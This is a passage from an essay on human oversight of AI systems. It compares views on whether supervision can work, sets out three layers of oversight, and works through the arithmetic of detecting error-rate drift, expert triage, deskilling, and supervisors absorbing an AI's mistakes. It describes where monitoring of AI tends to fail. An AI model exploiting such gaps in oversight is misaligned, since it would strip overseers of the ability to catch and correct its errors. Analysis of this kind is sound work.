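Gaube and colleagues are more optimistic. Their framework, which came out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, sets out conditions under which oversight could work. An organisation has to choose its supervisors deliberately, train them, and give them enough time, clear responsibilities and real power to intervene. Gaube and colleagues also accept, citing Green, that people may be unable to do some kinds of oversight.

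They divide oversight into at least three layers, which suggests that a single course won't suit everyone. The first two columns below follow their examples, and the third is a suggestion based on them.

| Layer | Who does it | What they would need to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | A radiologist who corrects one AI-written report | What the tool's mistakes look like |
| Systemic | A developer who checks whether the tool is getting worse | How to detect trends across thousands of cases |
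| Compliance | A hospital officer who can order the developer to retrain the model | What the rules require and what evidence to ask for |

The layers matter because one supervisor, however well trained, can't detect some failures. Suppose the error rate of the insurance system from earlier rises from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. A supervisor who checks 200 claims a week would come across an error every two and a half weeks on average instead of every five, and would probably put the change down to chance. The firm's 50 supervisors together would come across about 20 errors a week instead of about 10, and a developer looking at the totals could soon notice the increase.

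The weakness of the Dagstuhl framework is that nobody has shown how much oversight improves when an organisation meets all its conditions. Its measure of oversight is whether harm falls, which is sensible, but an employer can find that out only after putting people in the job.

Green and the Dagstuhl group are partly discussing different tasks. Anthropic's experiment supports Green on tasks where people approve one small step after another. The Berlin experiments support the Dagstuhl group because they show that the right kind of training can help. But no study yet shows people reliably supervising an AI agent over months of real work, so Green seems right to demand evidence first wherever a missed error could seriously hurt someone.

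### When checking the output takes years of expertise

For many systems, learning about the AI takes much less time than learning the task it performs. Someone who checks software that looks for bleeding in head scans has to be able to read the scans herself. In the United States, a radiologist spends four years at medical school and about five in postgraduate training. A two-and-a-half-week course on the software's failures would add about half a percent to that. Someone who checks software that sorts invoices might need a few days of bookkeeping training and the same course. The "necessary competence" in Article 26 can therefore take about three weeks or about nine years to acquire, so it is hard for a general law to set a number of hours.

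Experts are expensive, so employers may have less experienced people check most of the output and pass the doubtful cases to an expert. Gaube and colleagues include this kind of arrangement among their examples. Its results are limited by how well the first person judges which cases are doubtful. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 reports, 50 of them wrong, and a junior employee sends the expert 100 reports that include 30 of the errors. Even a perfect expert can't catch more than those 30. Training the expert further wouldn't raise that limit, but training the junior employee to recognise suspicious reports might raise it a lot.

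Expertise also has to match the task closely. Mitchell and colleagues point out that experts rely on AI too much when the work is slightly outside their field, as when an experienced programmer uses an agent to write code in an unfamiliar language. She may feel as competent as usual but miss mistakes that a specialist would see at once.

If employers give the AI the work that beginners used to learn from, they will eventually run short of people who can check the AI's work. Unaided practice helps experts stay competent, but beginners need far more of it to become experts. Suppose a hospital handles 100,000 scans a year and keeps 10% for people to read without AI. If each trainee needs 2,000 unaided scans a year, the hospital can train five radiologists at a time. The 10% and the 2,000 are invented, but a hospital could do the same calculation with its own figures before deciding how much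 work to automate.

Faas and colleagues warn that if supervisors take the shortcut of learning from the AI, their judgement can come to depend on the system they are supposed to assess. If the assistant explains a concept wrongly and a supervisor learns it that way, she will mark the same mistake as correct when it appears in a student's conversation. The shortcut is tempting because learning can make the work more rewarding. Some of the statistics tutors said that what they learned from the assistant was one of the few rewarding parts of reviewing it.
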